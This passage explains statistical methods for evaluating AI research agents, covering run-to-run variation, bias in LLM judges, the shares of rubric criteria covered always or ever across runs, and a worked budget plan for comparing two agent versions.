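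*TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes its main benchmark scores as averages over "three independent runs". But the full set has only 900 reports, one per system for nine systems on 100 tasks, so the three runs were most likely three rounds of scoring the same reports. The top two systems, both versions of the team's own agent, are 0.91 points apart on a 100-point scale. Scoring one report per task three times can't show whether the same version would come first again if the systems wrote new reports.

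Repeated runs don't have this problem when software can check the result, which it can't do for research reports. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use tools to act on images. Besides using LLM judges, it compares the final state of a simulated device with the state the task requires. This comparison always gives the same verdict for the same final state, so if the verdict changes between runs, something in the interaction has changed.

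Repeated marking by one judge also leaves that judge's bias in place. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that the error from choosing a particular judge doesn't shrink as the number of tasks grows. In a test with 141 AI answers to safety questions, differences in three judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance in the result. Using all three judges with three wordings of the instructions cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and eight repeats of everything cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

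If a judge model is equally strict with two agents, the gap between their scores is unaffected, but if it favours one of them, the gap is distorted. Repeated marking by the same judge doesn't remove that bias, so adding a second judge model is usually more useful than having the first mark the reports a fifth time.

### The same score from different content

An agent's reports can change from run to run even when their score stays the same. Suppose a rubric for the bus question has ten criteria, and two agents each write three reports.

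| | Criteria covered by Agent M | Criteria covered by Agent N |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Run 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Run 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Score in every run | 60% | 60% |
| Always covered | 60% | 20% |
| Ever covered | 60% | 100% |

Both agents score 60% in every run, so the variance of each agent's scores is zero. The *share always covered* is the share of criteria that every run meets, and the *share ever covered* is the share that at least one run meets. If criterion 3 concerns the depot's electricity connection, the council learns about it from every report by Agent M but from only one of Agent N's three reports.

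The first share shows what someone who reads a single report can count on, while the second matters more to someone who can combine several reports. The variance of findings in the last section also reflects changes in content, but it counts every finding, including ones readers don't need.

Bjarnason and colleagues report the equivalent figures for whole programming problems. One set-up solved 34.4% of them on an average run. Over five runs, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

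As the number of runs grows, the share of criteria always covered can only fall or stay the same, and the share ever covered can only rise or stay the same. To compare agents that ran different numbers of times, an evaluator can estimate both shares for the same number of randomly chosen runs, *k*. If *c* of an agent's *m* runs meet a criterion, the chance that all *k* chosen runs meet it is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The chance that at least one meets it is 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*). For a criterion met in three of five runs, two randomly chosen runs would both meet it 30% of the time, and at least one would meet it 90% of the time. Averaging each chance over all the criteria gives the corresponding share.

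Judge noise distorts these shares more than it distorts an average score, so marking each report several times helps more here. If an agent always covers a criterion but the judge overlooks it in 5% of markings, the criterion would appear covered in all five runs only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Taking the majority of three markings per report would raise this to 96%, if the judge's mistakes are independent.

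### Spending $2,500

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new version of its agent writes better reports than the old one. It has $2,500 and 100 suitable tasks. Each report costs $5 to produce and 50 cents to mark. The team first decides that a gain of 3 points would change its mind.

The team then runs a pilot on 20 tasks chosen at random, with two runs per version and two markings per report. Half the average squared difference between two markings of the same report gives *j*². Half the average squared difference between the two runs' average marks gives *r*² plus half of *j*², so the team subtracts half of *j*² to get *r*². The variance of the gap across tasks, minus the parts due to runs and markings, gives *g*². Twenty tasks give only rough estimates, but these are enough to rule out a hopeless design. The team should look only at these variances and not at which version is ahead,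 or it may be tempted to stop when the result looks good.

Suppose the pilot again gives 8 points for runs, 4 for markings and 6 for the gap. With one run on all 100 tasks, the team could expect to detect a gain of 2.8 × 1.40, or 3.9 points. Unlimited extra markings would lower this only to 3.6. With two runs and one marking, the variance is 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 1.16, the standard error is 1.08, and the detectable gain is 3.0 points. The team chooses two runs, and reports from the pilot count towards the total.

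| Step | New reports | Markings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on 20 tasks, two runs, two markings | 80 | 160 | $480 |
| Remaining 80 tasks, two runs, one marking | 320 | 320 | $1,760 |
| A second judge model marks all 400 reports | 0 | 400 | $200 |
| Five more runs per version on the most important task | 10 | 10 | $55 |
| Total | 410 | 890 | $2,495 |

The team averages the two runs on each task, then subtracts the old version's average from the new one's, which gives 100 differences. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √100, and it already includes random variation from the tasks, runs and marking. It would be wrong to treat the 200 reports per version as 200 separate tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o 64 times on each of 53 GAIA questions and correctly gave a margin of error of 8.7 points. Counting all 3,392 answers as separate questions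 would have given a margin of 1.4 points.

If the new version leads by 4 points with a standard error of 1.1, and the second judge also scores it higher, the team can adopt it. If the judges disagree about the winner, more runs won't help, and people need to read some of the disputed reports. A lead of 1.5 points would be inconclusive. The team could then look at how many criteria each version met in both runs, and at its seven reports on the most important task, to see whether the new version at least leaves out less from one run to the next.
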